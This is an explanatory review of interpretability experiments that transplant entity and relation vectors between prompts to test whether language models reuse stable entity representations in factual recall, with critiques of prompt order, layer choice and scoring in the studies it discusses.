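Suppose an experimenter takes the vector for France from "The capital of France is" and puts it in place of the vector for Japan in "The language of Japan is". The model could respond in several ways:

| Output | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| French | The receiver's relation acted on the donor's entity, as functional stability requires |
| Japanese | The transplant had no effect |
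| Paris | The vector brought the donor's relation or its answer along |
| Tokyo | The vector brought the donor's relation along, but not its entity |
| Nonsense | The rest of the network could not use the vector in this prompt |

We would expect the answer "French" if the model builds a single reusable vector for France. But this answer doesn't prove that the vector already contained "French", because the vector only needs to identify the country. The layers after the transplant could then look up the language.

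If the model encodes France anew for each question, we would expect it to answer "Paris". The vector might already contain that answer, which attention then copies, or it might contain "France" and "capital", from which later layers work out the answer again.

The two prompts should concern different countries. If both were about France, the model would output "French" whether the transplant worked or had no effect. A transplant between prompts about the same country can show only that a vector from another relation disrupts the answer, not that it helps produce it.

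### A transplant across relations

Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, ran this kind of test on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each donor prompt combined the entity of interest with an unrelated relation, and each receiver prompt combined the relation of interest with an unrelated entity. They averaged the donor's vectors at the last token of the entity's name and wrote the result over every token of the receiver's entity in the first 15 of 32 layers. A transplant succeeded if the model's top prediction matched its top prediction when they typed the donor's entity into the receiver.

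| Fact | Success in relation-first prompts | Success in entity-first prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 97.1% | 96.5% |
| Country of a food | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| Headquarters of a company | 93.6% | 96.6% |
| Maker of a product | 92.4% | 97.3% |
| Country of a landmark | 93.8% | 95.9% |
| Color of a fruit | 94.1% | 95.3% |

The entity-first column shows how well the procedure works when the donor's relation cannot influence the entity vector. It averages 96.5%, compared with 94.6% for the relation-first prompts. Even if the relation caused the whole gap, its effect would be only about two points, and the different wording of the templates could explain some of the gap.

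This is strong evidence for functional stability, but the test was fairly easy. The transplant covered the earliest layers, where a vector still differs little from the name itself. Wang and Xu also checked only the first token of each answer, and used only facts the models already completed correctly. Their accuracies don't show what the models output when they failed, so it is unclear whether any failures were of the "Paris" kind.

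### When the relation and the entity take effect

Agarwal studied when each part of a question begins to control the answer. The experiments used four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters and eight families of prompts. The answer is a country's capital or language in two families, a chemical symbol in one, and a word such as a plural, past tense or opposite in the other five. Agarwal calls the input an entity in every family, even when it is a verb such as "walk". All eight templates put the relation before the entity, as in "The official language of {X} is" and "The plural of {X} is".

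The first experiment transplanted hidden states at the final position instead of the entity position, testing every second layer. It had two versions:

- In relation transfer, the donor asks for the language of France and the receiver for its capital. Success is "French".
- In entity transfer, the donor asks for the capital of Japan and the receiver for the capital of France. Success is "Tokyo".

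The onset is the first tested layer where success exceeds 40% and stays above it at the next tested layer. The table lists the onset layers and the results of two further experiments described below.

| Model | Number of layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Donor's answer overtakes | Final position overtakes entity position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 18–20 |
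| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 18 | 20–22 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 24 | 24–26 |

The relation took effect 10 to 16 layers before the entity, or 31% to 44% of the model's depth. The order is much more certain than the size of the gap, because when Agarwal varied the threshold from 20% to 50%, the order stayed the same in every model while the gap ranged from 4 to 20 layers.

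To check whether "French" was simply copied from the donor's answer, Agarwal used a donor prompt about a different entity, such as one asking for the language of Japan, while the receiver prompt still asked for the capital of France. The model would then output "Japanese" if the transplant copied the donor's answer, and "French" if it applied the donor's relation to the receiver's entity. At the most effective layer in each model, 79% to 86% of the transplants applied the relation to the receiver's entity and at most 11% copied the donor's answer.

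The second experiment tracked this conflict across all the tested layers. In middle layers, answers like "French" dominated, which Agarwal counts as a win for the relation. In late layers, answers like "Japanese" dominated, which count as a win for the entity. This second label is somewhat misleading, because "Japanese" depends on both the donor's entity and its relation. If only the entity had moved, the answer would have been "Tokyo", for which the experiment has no separate category.

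Late hidden states at the final position may just contain the next word, since transplants from unrelated donors also overwrote the answer there, in as many as 92% to 97% of cases depending on the model. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, found a similar division with entity-first prompts. They replaced all the hidden states at the final position up to a chosen layer. When that layer was between 9 and 17, the model applied the donor's relation to the receiver's entity in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the kind of fact. When it was 18 or later, the model gave the donor's own answer in 87% to 98% of cases.

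In another experiment, Agarwal added a direction to the hidden states instead of replacing them. Each relation direction was the average difference between prompts that shared an entity but had different relations. In middle layers, relation directions produced the intended answer in 62% to 77% of cases, compared with 1% to 25% for entity directions, which represented a change of entity. In late layers, entity directions succeeded in 43% to 95% of cases and relation directions in 41% to 76%, so information about the relation evidently remains usable after the entity takes effect.

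### When the entity position stops mattering

Agarwal ruled out the possibility that entity transfer starts late because the model identifies the entity late. The evidence came from comparing transplants at the entity position with transplants at the final position, using 83 pairs of prompts that shared a relation but had different entities.

In early and middle layers, transplants at the entity position succeeded at least 90% of the time, but those at the final position succeeded in only about 2.4% of cases. In late layers, success at the final position rose to 88% to 97%, while transplants at the entity position hardly affected the answer. Information about the entity was available early but only later reached the final position, where the model makes its prediction.

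*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that the effective position moves in the same way in a task that doesn't involve stored facts. Three models had to complete "the student will be seen by the" with "linguist" or "actor", depending on the preceding sentence.

This limits what late layers can show about stability. France's vector at layer 30 of a 32-layer model could change completely with the relation, and the change could have almost no effect on the answer. A failed transplant at that layer also isn't evidence that each question requires a different France vector.

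The donor and receiver prompts in Agarwal's test always had the same relation, so even a vector useful only for questions about capitals would have passed at the entity position. The same prompts could be used to test transplants across relations, because every template puts the relation before the entity. This would only require pairing a donor prompt about a capital with a receiver prompt about a language and transplanting the vector at the entity position.

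### How much of the effect carries over

A transplant can produce the expected answer without reproducing the full effect of changing the entity. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, measured how much of the effect it reproduces. One of their examples replaces the software SLIB with JDeveloper:

1. Ask for SLIB's programming language and then for JDeveloper's, and record how the hidden states halfway through the model differ.
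2. Ask for SLIB's developer and add this difference to the hidden states.
3. Measure how far the balance shifts between JDeveloper's two answers, "Oracle Corporation" and "Java".
4. Compare this with the shift when the name JDeveloper is actually in the developer question.

The balance is the log probability of one answer minus that of the other. If the actual shift is $\delta$ and the transplant produces $\hat\delta$, the error is $|\hat\delta - \delta|$. Without a transplant, the error would be $|\delta|$. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the transplant reduced the average error by 45%, from 2.87 to 1.57. Across three sets of facts, the reductions ranged from 38% to 51% for Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters.

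A transplant can remove half of the error without producing the right answer to each question. Suppose that actually naming JDeveloper moves the developer question 3 units toward Oracle and the language question 1 unit toward Oracle. These movements combine a shared shift of 2 units toward Oracle with a shift of 1 unit toward each question's own answer. A transplant that moves both questions 2 units toward Oracle reproduces only the shared shift, but it reduces the average error from 2 to 1.

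Similarly, transplants in the smallest models mainly reproduced the shared shift. On the first set of facts, the error in the question-specific part fell by only 9% in Qwen2.5-0.5B and rose by 11% in Llama-3.2-1B. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell by 34% to 36% on two new sets of facts, while transplanting the change recorded for a different pair of entities reduced it by at most 5%.

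Another experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the idea of a reusable vector more directly. They recorded the effect of changing the name in neutral prompts such as "Tell me about X." and added the same change at the name in both questions. The error in the question-specific part fell in 60 to 83 of 99 groups of questions, depending on the model, and fell more than with random changes. Because the added change was the same in both questions, the question must have determined how the model used it.

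Most of these transplants also covered the words after the name, so they don't show the effect of the entity position alone. In a separate scan, Chen and colleagues transferred only the changes at the name. Up to the middle of the model, changes from a question about another relation removed somewhat less error than the receiving question's own changes did. Questions about different relations were also worded differently, so this small loss can't be attributed to the relation alone.

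When the models in Chen and colleagues' experiments wrote out their answers, a transplant reproduced the complete answer for only 5% to 23% of the questions. Wang and Xu report success rates above 90%, but differences in method may explain the gap. Chen and colleagues did not select facts that the models knew, and they required the whole answer instead of its first token. They also made the transplant only halfway through the model, where the original name had already influenced other tokens.

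### Vectors taken from ordinary text

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) take a hidden state from any text, not just a question, and insert it into a second prompt designed to reveal what it contains. For example, they record the vector at the end of "United States" in a Wikipedia sentence and put it in place of "x" in "The largest city in x". If the model continues with "New York City", it could get that fact from the vector. The vector can be inserted at a different layer from the one it was taken from.

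They tested this on 12 kinds of facts in GPT-J, using five Wikipedia sentences for each entity and comparing the results with a linear probe:

| Fact | Patchscope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of a substance | 92% | 74% |
| Country of a food | 64% | 5% |
| Currency of a country | 51% | 18% |
| CEO of a company | 48% | 5% |
| Constellation of a star | 18% | 18% |

These figures average over all donor layers, including late ones, where the method usually works less well. Entity vectors from ordinary text can therefore supply the facts needed to answer a new question. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not control which facts the Wikipedia sentences were about, so the results can't show how much the relation in the donor sentence matters.

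The result for CEOs is notable because the linear decoders that Hernandez and colleagues fitted failed almost completely on them. But it doesn't settle whether the company's vector contains the CEO's name, because the layers after the transplant can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out. Functional stability is compatible with either the vector containing the name or later layers adding it.

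The scoring was generous. A transplant counted as correct if the answer appeared within 20 tokens for at least one receiver layer, and GPT-J has 28 layers. If each layer had an independent 5% chance of producing the answer by luck, at least one would succeed 76% of the time. The layers are far from independent, so luck probably inflates the success rate much less than this. Scoring random vectors the same way would show by how much.

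### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

Replacing the whole vector for Paris with the one for Tokyo should change the continent, country and language together. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether interpretability methods can change one of these attributes without changing the others. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

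For example, a method identifies the part of a city's vector that encodes its continent. The experimenter replaces that part of the Paris vector with the corresponding part from "Tokyo is a large city". "Paris is in the continent of" should now lead to "Asia", while "People in Paris speak" should still lead to "French". The benchmark has three scores:

- Cause is the share of cases in which the targeted attribute changes as intended.
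- Iso is the share in which other attributes stay the same.
- Disentangle is the average of the two.

The most successful methods build on distributed alignment search, or DAS, which learns a small set of directions to exchange. If the rows of $W$ are perpendicular unit vectors for these directions, the new hidden state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{receiver}} + W^\top W\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{receiver}})$$

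The receiver keeps everything outside the chosen directions. If $W$ covers all directions, this is ordinary activation patching.

DAS trains the directions only to change the targeted attribute. A second version, MDAS, also trains them to preserve the others. For cities that were not in the training data, the results in Llama-2-7B were:

| Targeted attribute | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | MDAS: Cause | MDAS: Iso |
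|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86% | 67% | 69% | 92% |
| Country | 84% | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| Language | 74% | 36% | 52% | 86% |

DAS usually changed the country, but most of the other attributes changed with it. MDAS left the other attributes unchanged more often, but it also changed the country less often. Country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, while language and continent were easier to separate. One explanation is that the model derives a city's language partly from its country, so changing the country would also change the language.

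Entity vectors can be functionally stable and still get a low Disentangle score, which is the average of the Cause and Iso scores. If whole vectors worked perfectly in every prompt, replacing them would give a Cause score of 100% and an Iso score near zero, so the Disentangle score would be about 50%. The actual score for whole vectors was about 40%, but it doesn't show how often the targeted attribute changed.

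The donor prompts in *RAVEL* are about other attributes or none, so its successful transplants move entity vectors between contexts. However, in many of its prompts the entity comes before the question, as in "Paris is in the continent of", so the entity vector cannot depend on the question. Other prompts start with solved examples that reveal the relation. Scoring donors with these examples separately would be a useful test of stability across relations.

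*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to Llama-3-8B with a second network that selects both the tokens and the directions to exchange. One example moves the country from the prompt "The city of Macheng's official language is" to the prompt "Springfield is a city in the country of", so that the answer becomes "China".

Reusable entity vectors may also form when a prompt never names the entity. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studies problems in which a model must infer an unnamed country to get from the query to the answer. The output of one group of attention heads at the final position transferred well between problems with different kinds of queries and answers.

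### False positives and false negatives

Copied answers are easiest to detect when each possible output starts with a different token. With first-token scoring, "New Delhi" could count as a success when the expected answer is "New York". Donor text that states the answer can also produce a false success, including in repeated prompts.

Trained methods can also produce false positives. Sun and colleagues warn that a sufficiently powerful method may inject new information into the model instead of finding what is already there. Patching a whole vector avoids this problem because it involves no training. *MIB* reports both the average result across layers and the result for the best layer, to show how much results depend on the choice of layer.

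False negatives often come from choosing the wrong layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used Vicuna-13B to generate descriptions of the vector at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The output described a country at layers 1 to 3, a royal title at layers 4 and 5, and Diana only at layer 6. A transplant from layer 2 would therefore carry a representation of Wales into the receiving prompt, and its failure would not show whether Diana's vector is stable.

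Choosing the wrong position causes similar errors. If the receiver is about South Korea and the experimenter overwrites only "Korea", the word "South" remains and can still affect the answer. Overwriting the whole name, as Wang and Xu did, avoids this. Traces of the original token in earlier layers can also interfere. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the placeholder "x" affected some of their longer outputs this way.

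A missing formatting token can make transplants fail. Chen and colleagues first tested Gemma-2-2B without the special token that normally starts its input, and the transplants removed only 22% of the error on the first set of facts. With the token restored, the transplants removed 58% to 68% across the three sets. The token also made the shifts larger, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the early failures clearly came more from the input format than from the relations.

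## What changes when the relation comes before the entity

Wang and Xu's transplants worked almost as well in relation-first prompts as in entity-first ones. The model could still compute the answer differently in the two orders, because the causal mask makes the information available to each token depend on the order.

### Two routes to one answer

| Token | What it can draw on in "France's capital is" | What it can draw on in "The capital of France is" |
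|---|---|---|
| France | Only itself | The, capital, of |
| capital | France, 's | The |
| is | All earlier tokens | All earlier tokens |

In the entity-first prompt, the model can use the vector for "France" when it processes "capital", so it can combine the entity and the relation there as well as at "is". Hochman and colleagues cite earlier work in which models retrieved facts at both positions when the entity came first.

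In a relation-first prompt such as "The capital of France is", the vector at "capital" is the same whether France or Japan follows. The model can combine the entity and the relation at "France" or at "is".

In this prompt, the vector for "France" could hold many facts, as in the three-step account, or little more than the one fact that the question needs. These possibilities predict different results:

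| Experiment in relation-first prompts | If "France" gathers many facts | If "France" gathers only the needed fact | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant France's vector from a language prompt into a capital prompt | The model answers "Paris" | The model fails | Wang and Xu: about 95% success for transplants across the first 15 layers |
| Decode "Paris" from France's vector in the language prompt | Works | Fails | None; Hernandez and colleagues compared questions only with bare names |
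| Block attention from "France" to "capital" | Little effect | "Paris" becomes less likely | None |
| Block attention from "is" to "capital" | Much harm | Less harm, because "France" also carries the information | Geva and colleagues: more harm than in entity-first prompts, but with a confound |
| Find the layer after which "France" needs no further processing | Same as in entity-first prompts | Possibly earlier | Hochman and colleagues: no strong trend |

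The third experiment is the most direct test of whether the model uses the relation at the entity position. Geva and colleagues blocked attention only into the final position, so they left the route from "capital" to "France" open. A full version would block attention in every layer and have three runs:

1. Block "France" from drawing on the words that express the relation. If "Paris" becomes less likely, the vector for "France" normally takes in something useful from them.
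2. Block "is" from drawing on those words. If the model still answers "Paris", information about the relation must have passed through "France".
3. Block both routes. The model should now lose the answer, unless it can guess the capital from the country alone.

The second run is needed because a null result in the first would be ambiguous. The final position can attend directly to "capital", which could make up for anything missing from the vector for "France".

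### Blocking the relation in both orders

Geva and colleagues split their prompts by whether the entity came at the very start and repeated their attention-blocking experiment on each group. Information about the entity reached the final position in the same range of layers in both groups. Blocking the relation's tokens did more harm, and did so over more layers, when those tokens came first.

Geva and colleagues attribute the difference to the first token of the prompt. Blocking the final position from attending to that token usually makes the answer much less likely, whatever the token is. A common explanation is that attention weights must add up to 1, and many heads put their leftover weight on the first token when nothing else matches well. If "France" carried information about the relation to the final position, we would expect the difference to go the other way, because the final position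 would depend less on reading the relation directly.

In "France's capital is", blocking the entity also blocks the first token. In "The capital of France is", the first token is "The", which counts as part of the relation. The harm from blocking the first token is therefore attributed to the entity in the first prompt and to the relation in the second.

Geva and colleagues measured this effect by repeating their main experiment without blocking the first token. The maximum loss from blocking the entity fell from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the loss from blocking the rest of the prompt fell from about 20% to less than 5%. These drops show that the first token matters a great deal, but the figures combine both prompt orders, and the first token might not account for the whole difference between them.

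The rule for sorting prompts adds some noise because it counts a prompt as entity-first only if the entity is at the start. It would count "In Nykarleby, the language spoken is" as relation-first, even though the entity comes before the relation and Hochman and colleagues use the same sentence as an example of an entity-first prompt.

### Restoring the final position in both orders

Wang and colleagues adapted causal tracing to find the layers at which information about the entity and the relation reaches the final position. They added noise to either the entity or the relation, then restored hidden states at the final position one at a time. Their main template, "Given France, the capital of this country is", puts the entity first. In Mistral-7B, restoring a state from layers 4 to 15 repaired damage to the relation but not to the entity. Restoring one from layer 16 onward repaired both.

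Wang and colleagues then tried two relation-first templates, "If I want to know the capital of France, the answer is" and "Tell me that the capital of France is". The relation's effect still appeared in earlier layers than the entity's, but the gap was much less clear. Citing Geva and colleagues, they suggest that a position bias might be responsible.

The bias that Geva and colleagues found can't easily explain this result. The first tokens of the three templates are "Given", "If" and "Tell", which belong to neither the entity nor the relation, so they received no noise. Distance is a more plausible factor. "France" is next to the final token in "Tell me that the capital of France is", but several words away from it in the entity-first template.

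Noise on the earlier word also corrupts the vector for the later word, which draws on it. In a relation-first prompt, noise on "capital" therefore corrupts "France" as well. In an entity-first prompt, noise on "France" corrupts "capital", but noise on "capital" leaves "France" intact. The gap would shrink if some information about the relation passed through "France" and reached the final position later, or if information about the entity arrived earlier. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

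Agarwal used only relation-first prompts and still found that the relation took effect at the final position 10 to 16 layers earlier than the entity did. Putting the relation first therefore doesn't always remove the gap.

### How many layers the entity needs

Hochman and colleagues compared the two orders in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used GPT-4o to sort their CounterFact prompts into entity-first and relation-first. For each prompt, they measured two things at the entity position:

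- The sufficient layer is the earliest one after which the vector needs no further processing.
- The path length is the number of layers in a minimal set that still produces the answer, counting the starting vector as one. Over all prompts, it averaged 5.9 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen.

They found no strong effect of order on either. The only visible difference was in Llama, where the paths seemed to end in later layers when the entity came first. A vector that had to hold only one fact might well be ready in an earlier layer, so this gives slight support to the idea that less information is gathered at "France" when the relation comes first. But the difference could easily be chance, since it did not appear in Qwen and few of the prompts put the entity first.

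The choice of relations could also produce such a difference. In some cases, broad relations such as a place's continent needed fewer layers than specific ones such as a company's headquarters, although the ranking varied between the models. For example, continent questions might always finish at layer 3 and headquarters questions at layer 7, whatever the order. If 80% of the entity-first prompts asked about continents and only 20% of the relation-first prompts did, the averages would be 3.8 and 6.2, and the difference would come entirely from the mix of questions. Hochman and colleagues compared only relations with at least 50 prompts, but they counted both orders together, so a relation could qualify with very few prompts in one order.

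In entity-first prompts, the vector for "France" is the same whichever relation follows, but the sufficient layer can still differ between relations because the later tokens may use different information from that vector. An early sufficient layer therefore isn't evidence that the entity's vector was specialized for the question.

### A fairer comparison of the two orders

All three comparisons changed something besides the order. A better design would use every entity and relation in both orders and compare the results within each pair:

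| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The two orders contain different relations | Write every fact in both orders |
| The templates differ in wording | Use several templates for each order and check whether the result depends on them |
| The first token belongs to the entity in one order and to the relation in the other | Start every prompt with the same neutral word, such as "Fact:", and never block it |
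| The entity is closer to the end in one order | Add neutral words at the end and vary their number |

Swapping the order of the entity and the relation also changes how far each is from the end of the prompt, so the effects of order and distance can't be fully separated. If the difference between the two orders stays the same as the text after both gets longer, distance is less likely to be the cause.

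The three studies also kept only prompts that the models answered correctly. This makes sense for studying how recall works, but it hides any effect of order on whether recall succeeds. If a model could name the capital of some small country only when the relation came first, the studies would have excluded the entity-first prompt before comparing the two orders.

### When the prompt supplies the information

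Prompt order affects accuracy when the model has to find the answer in a text. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 decoder-only models a passage, a question about it and four possible answers. The models answered 69.3% of the questions correctly when the passage came first, but only 54.5% when it came last, which was hardly better than with no passage at all.

Ok and Lee tested three explanations for the accuracy gap between prompts that put the passage first and prompts that put it last. Unfamiliarity with the passage-last order probably explains little of the gap, because the gap was almost the same before and after instruction tuning, and five solved examples in that order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Forgetting the options while processing the passage also seems an unlikely cause, because the models could reproduce 94.7% of the options when the passage came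 last, slightly more than when it came first.

The third explanation is the causal mask. When the passage comes last, the vectors for the options can't contain any information from it, so the model has to compare the passage with the options at the final position.

Results from models that don't process text strictly from left to right support this explanation. The gap was 2.3 points in the Flan-T5 models, which process the whole prompt with a bidirectional encoder, and close to zero in Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model. FalconMamba-7B, which has no attention but still processes text from left to right, had an 18.5-point gap. BERT and similar encoders had almost no gap, but this is weaker evidence because Ok and Lee liken them to small Mamba models that performed close to chance.

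They also intervened in the decoder-only models:

| Intervention | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage first: block the options from drawing on the passage | 69.3% | 42.5% |
| Passage last: insert the option vectors from the passage-first prompt | 54.5% | 60.5% |
| Passage last: repeat the options after the passage | 54.5% | 62.8% |

The first intervention lowered accuracy far below the passage-last level, so it must have done more than reproduce the effect of the order, perhaps because the models were never trained with such a block. Inserting the option vectors closed about 40% of the gap, and repeating the options closed 56%. Information missing from the option vectors is evidently a large part of the problem, but these results don't explain the rest.

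The mask also keeps information about the question out of the vector for "France" in "France's capital is", but here the model still has the evidence it needs. The name "France" is enough for it to retrieve Paris from its parameters, and the final position can select Paris later. By contrast, the model can't evaluate an option such as "in 1912" until it has processed the passage. The gap of 14.7 points therefore doesn't show how much order affects the recall of stored facts.

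### Finding a stated fact by its place in the list

When a prompt states several facts and then asks about one of them, the model could find the right fact by the name in the question or by its place in the list. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." followed by "What does Bob eat?". The hypothesis is that, in the later middle layers, the hidden state at the final position is approximately

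$$h = c + a_p$$

where $c$ depends on the particular list and $a_p$ depends only on the place $p$ of the fact in it. Changing the question from Alice to Bob should then add $a_2 - a_1$, whatever the names and foods are.

To test this, Zhou averaged the change over many lists and added the result to the hidden state for a question about a new list. With four facts to choose from, Qwen2.5-7B then gave the answer that belonged to the intended place in 84% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36%. Random changes of the same size almost never produced that answer.

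The hidden state depended more on the fact's place in the order of facts than on the name's place in the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. In such cases, the hidden state was closer to the typical state for the fact's place than to the typical state for the name's place at least 96% of the time in every model.

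Zhou also changed the relation while keeping the person the same, using lists that stated both what Alice eats and what she carries. Zhou then rearranged the facts and compared two changes to the hidden state. One matched the facts' new positions, and the other came from the same pair of questions in the old arrangement. In Qwen, the first produced the intended answer in 61.6% of cases and the second in 22.6%. Neither worked in Llama, but even inserting the hidden state for the correct question succeeded only 11.8% of the time, so the test gives little information about that model.

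A new relation therefore moves Qwen's hidden state toward another position in the list. Facts stored in the model's weights, such as France's capital, have no such position because they aren't listed in the prompt. The measurements also come from the end of the question, not the entity position. The facts precede the question in these prompts, so the causal mask guarantees that the vector for "Alice" in the list is the same whichever question follows.

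The result matters for the design of recall experiments. If a prompt states the relevant facts, for example in a set of solved cases that includes France, the model can find the answer by its place in the text. A successful transplant at the final position could then transfer information about the answer's place in the list instead of a relation or an entity.

### Repeating the prompt

Repeating a prompt, which lets early words draw on later ones, can also improve a model's answers. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this on seven commercial models, including versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude. Without step-by-step reasoning, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly lowered it. Padding the prompt to the same length with periods didn't help, so the gains did not come from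 length alone. With step-by-step reasoning, there were 5 improvements, 1 decline and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because models often begin their reasoning by restating the question.

A full second copy may not be necessary. *PARTREP* (2026) repeats only the tokens that are hardest to predict from the text before them. It keeps most of the benefit while using 59% of the memory that full repetition needs for the prompt.

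Some of the benchmarks that Leviathan and colleagues used, such as MMLU-Pro, depend on stored knowledge, but the questions come with possible answers. Repetition could help the model compare these options with the question, and the gains were larger when the options came first. The results therefore don't establish that repetition improves recall. Testing that would require open questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", asked once and then twice.

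### When the question changes the vectors but not the answer

Relation-first prompts have a close parallel in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. When the question comes before the image, it can influence the image's vectors, just as "capital" can influence those of "France". In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) measured this influence and its effect on accuracy, mainly in Qwen3-VL-8B.

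The vectors for parts of the image had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to those from the image alone when the question came last, and 0.86 when it came first. A question that comes last can't affect the image vectors, so the 0.91 reflects only the general instructions at the start of the prompt. With the question first, the vectors also shifted toward concepts in the question. But accuracy on NaturalBench, a set of difficult questions about images, was lower with the question first (27.0%) than with it last (35.1%). Three of the four other models were also less accurate with the question first, while Gemma-3-27B did about equally well in both orders.

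The reason was that the final position made little use of a question so far away. Abhinandan and colleagues blocked its attention to the question or to the image in every layer:

| Blocked | Change in accuracy, question first | Change in accuracy, question last |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.4 points | −5.6 points |
| Image | −9.6 points | 0.0 points |

Putting the question both before and after the image raised accuracy on NaturalBench to 35.0%, 8 points higher than putting it only before. The causal mask makes the image vectors identical in these two prompts, so the entire gain came from what followed the image. The first question's influence on the image vectors made no visible difference on this benchmark. On Winoground, which tests matching captions to images, accuracy was 37.5% when the question was asked twice and 31.8% when it was asked only at the end, so the first copy may sometimes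 help.

A short question about a stored fact is unlikely to have the same problem. The image took up about 2,300 tokens, while a single token separates "capital" from "France" in "The capital of France is". Geva and colleagues also found that blocking the relation does considerable harm when it comes first, so the final position clearly reads the relation in short prompts. But a relation could change an entity's vector, even in the direction of the answer, without the model using that change.

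## Whether consistent entity vectors go with correct answers

Models may answer more accurately about entities whose vectors stay consistent across questions. If they do, the consistency might cause the accuracy, or the same training data might produce both.

### Relating stability to accuracy

To test this with named entities, an experimenter needs a stability score and an accuracy for each one. One possible score for an entity $e$ is

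$$S_e = 1 - \frac{W_e}{B_e}$$

where $W_e$ is the average squared distance between the entity's vectors under different relations, and $B_e$ is the average squared distance to other entities of the same type under the same relation. In the earlier example with France and Japan, these distances were 4 and 36, so France scores about 0.89. The accuracy is the share of questions about the entity that the model answers correctly, preferably questions about relations that did not contribute to the score.

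The prompts must be relation-first and include facts that the model doesn't know. Most studies of recall discard such facts, but doing so here would make accuracy 100% for every entity.

Entity frequency can create a spurious correlation between stability and accuracy. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about 100 famous entities and 40% of questions about 100 obscure ones, and that stability makes no difference to accuracy within either group. If 80 of the famous entities and 20 of the obscure ones have stable vectors, the model will be 80% accurate on stable entities and 50% accurate on unstable ones, a 30-point gap due entirely to fame.

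A regression can separate these effects:

$$\log\frac{p_{er}}{1-p_{er}} = \alpha_r + \beta S_e + \gamma \log f_e$$

Here $p_{er}$ is the probability of a correct answer about entity $e$ and relation $r$, $\alpha_r$ is how easy the relation is, and $f_e$ is how often the entity appears in the training text. A positive $\beta$ means the model is more accurate on stable entities than on equally frequent unstable ones. The answers to ten questions about France are not independent, so the uncertainty in $\beta$ depends mainly on the number of entities.

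The frequency effect has to be estimated separately for each model. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that contradicted facts the models had memorized. Models generally relied more on memory for frequent entities, but this effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Rephrasing the question alone changed how often a model relied on memory by up to 80 percentage points, so the phrasing should also stay fixed.

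A single difficulty value for each relation may also be too simple. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares direct questions with ones that refer to the entity indirectly. Indirect reference lowers accuracy, and the size of the drop varies substantially between relations, so it is worth letting $\beta$ differ between them.

Even with these controls, the regression shows only a correlation. Several studies have trained models from scratch on data the researchers controlled, which can give better evidence about causes.

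### Entities that the model has to infer

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-layer model on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, where it had to answer two-step questions. A real-world equivalent is "France, capital, river", where the model has to get from France to Paris and then from Paris to the Seine. Paris, the intermediate entity, never appears in the prompt.

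The model saw all 40,000 facts on their own during training. Of these, 95% also appeared as steps in two-step training questions, and the other 5% did not. I will call these chained and isolated facts. The test questions combined them in ways the model had not seen:

| First fact | Second fact | Does the model learn to answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Chained | Chained | Yes, well after it has memorized the training data |
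| Isolated | Chained | Yes, but later still |
| Chained | Isolated | No |
| Isolated | Isolated | No |

To follow the intermediate entity during training, Ye and colleagues read the hidden state at the first relation ("capital" in the example) after layer 5. They collected these vectors from questions that reach the same entity by different routes, as "France, capital" and "Louvre, city" both lead to Paris. If an entity has $n$ such vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$ from chained facts, its cohesion score is

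$$\text{cohesion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(h_i, c), \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

A second score, alignment, is the average cosine between the same center $c$ and the entity's vectors from isolated facts. Both scores are averaged over all intermediate entities.

Ye and colleagues plot the scores over training. Cohesion rose steadily as the model learned to combine chained facts in new ways. Alignment began to rise later, together with accuracy on questions that start from an isolated fact.

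As in the purity test, each vector contributes to its own center, so the cohesion score needs a baseline. For vectors of equal length whose pairwise cosines all equal $\rho$, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

On average, about 19 chained facts lead to each entity in this data, so unrelated vectors would score about 0.23. With two vectors per entity, as in a test with just the capital and language prompts, they would score 0.71. The score also doesn't account for other entities, so a direction shared by all vectors would raise it. Alignment avoids the first problem, inflated scores for unrelated vectors, because the tested vectors do not contribute to the center.

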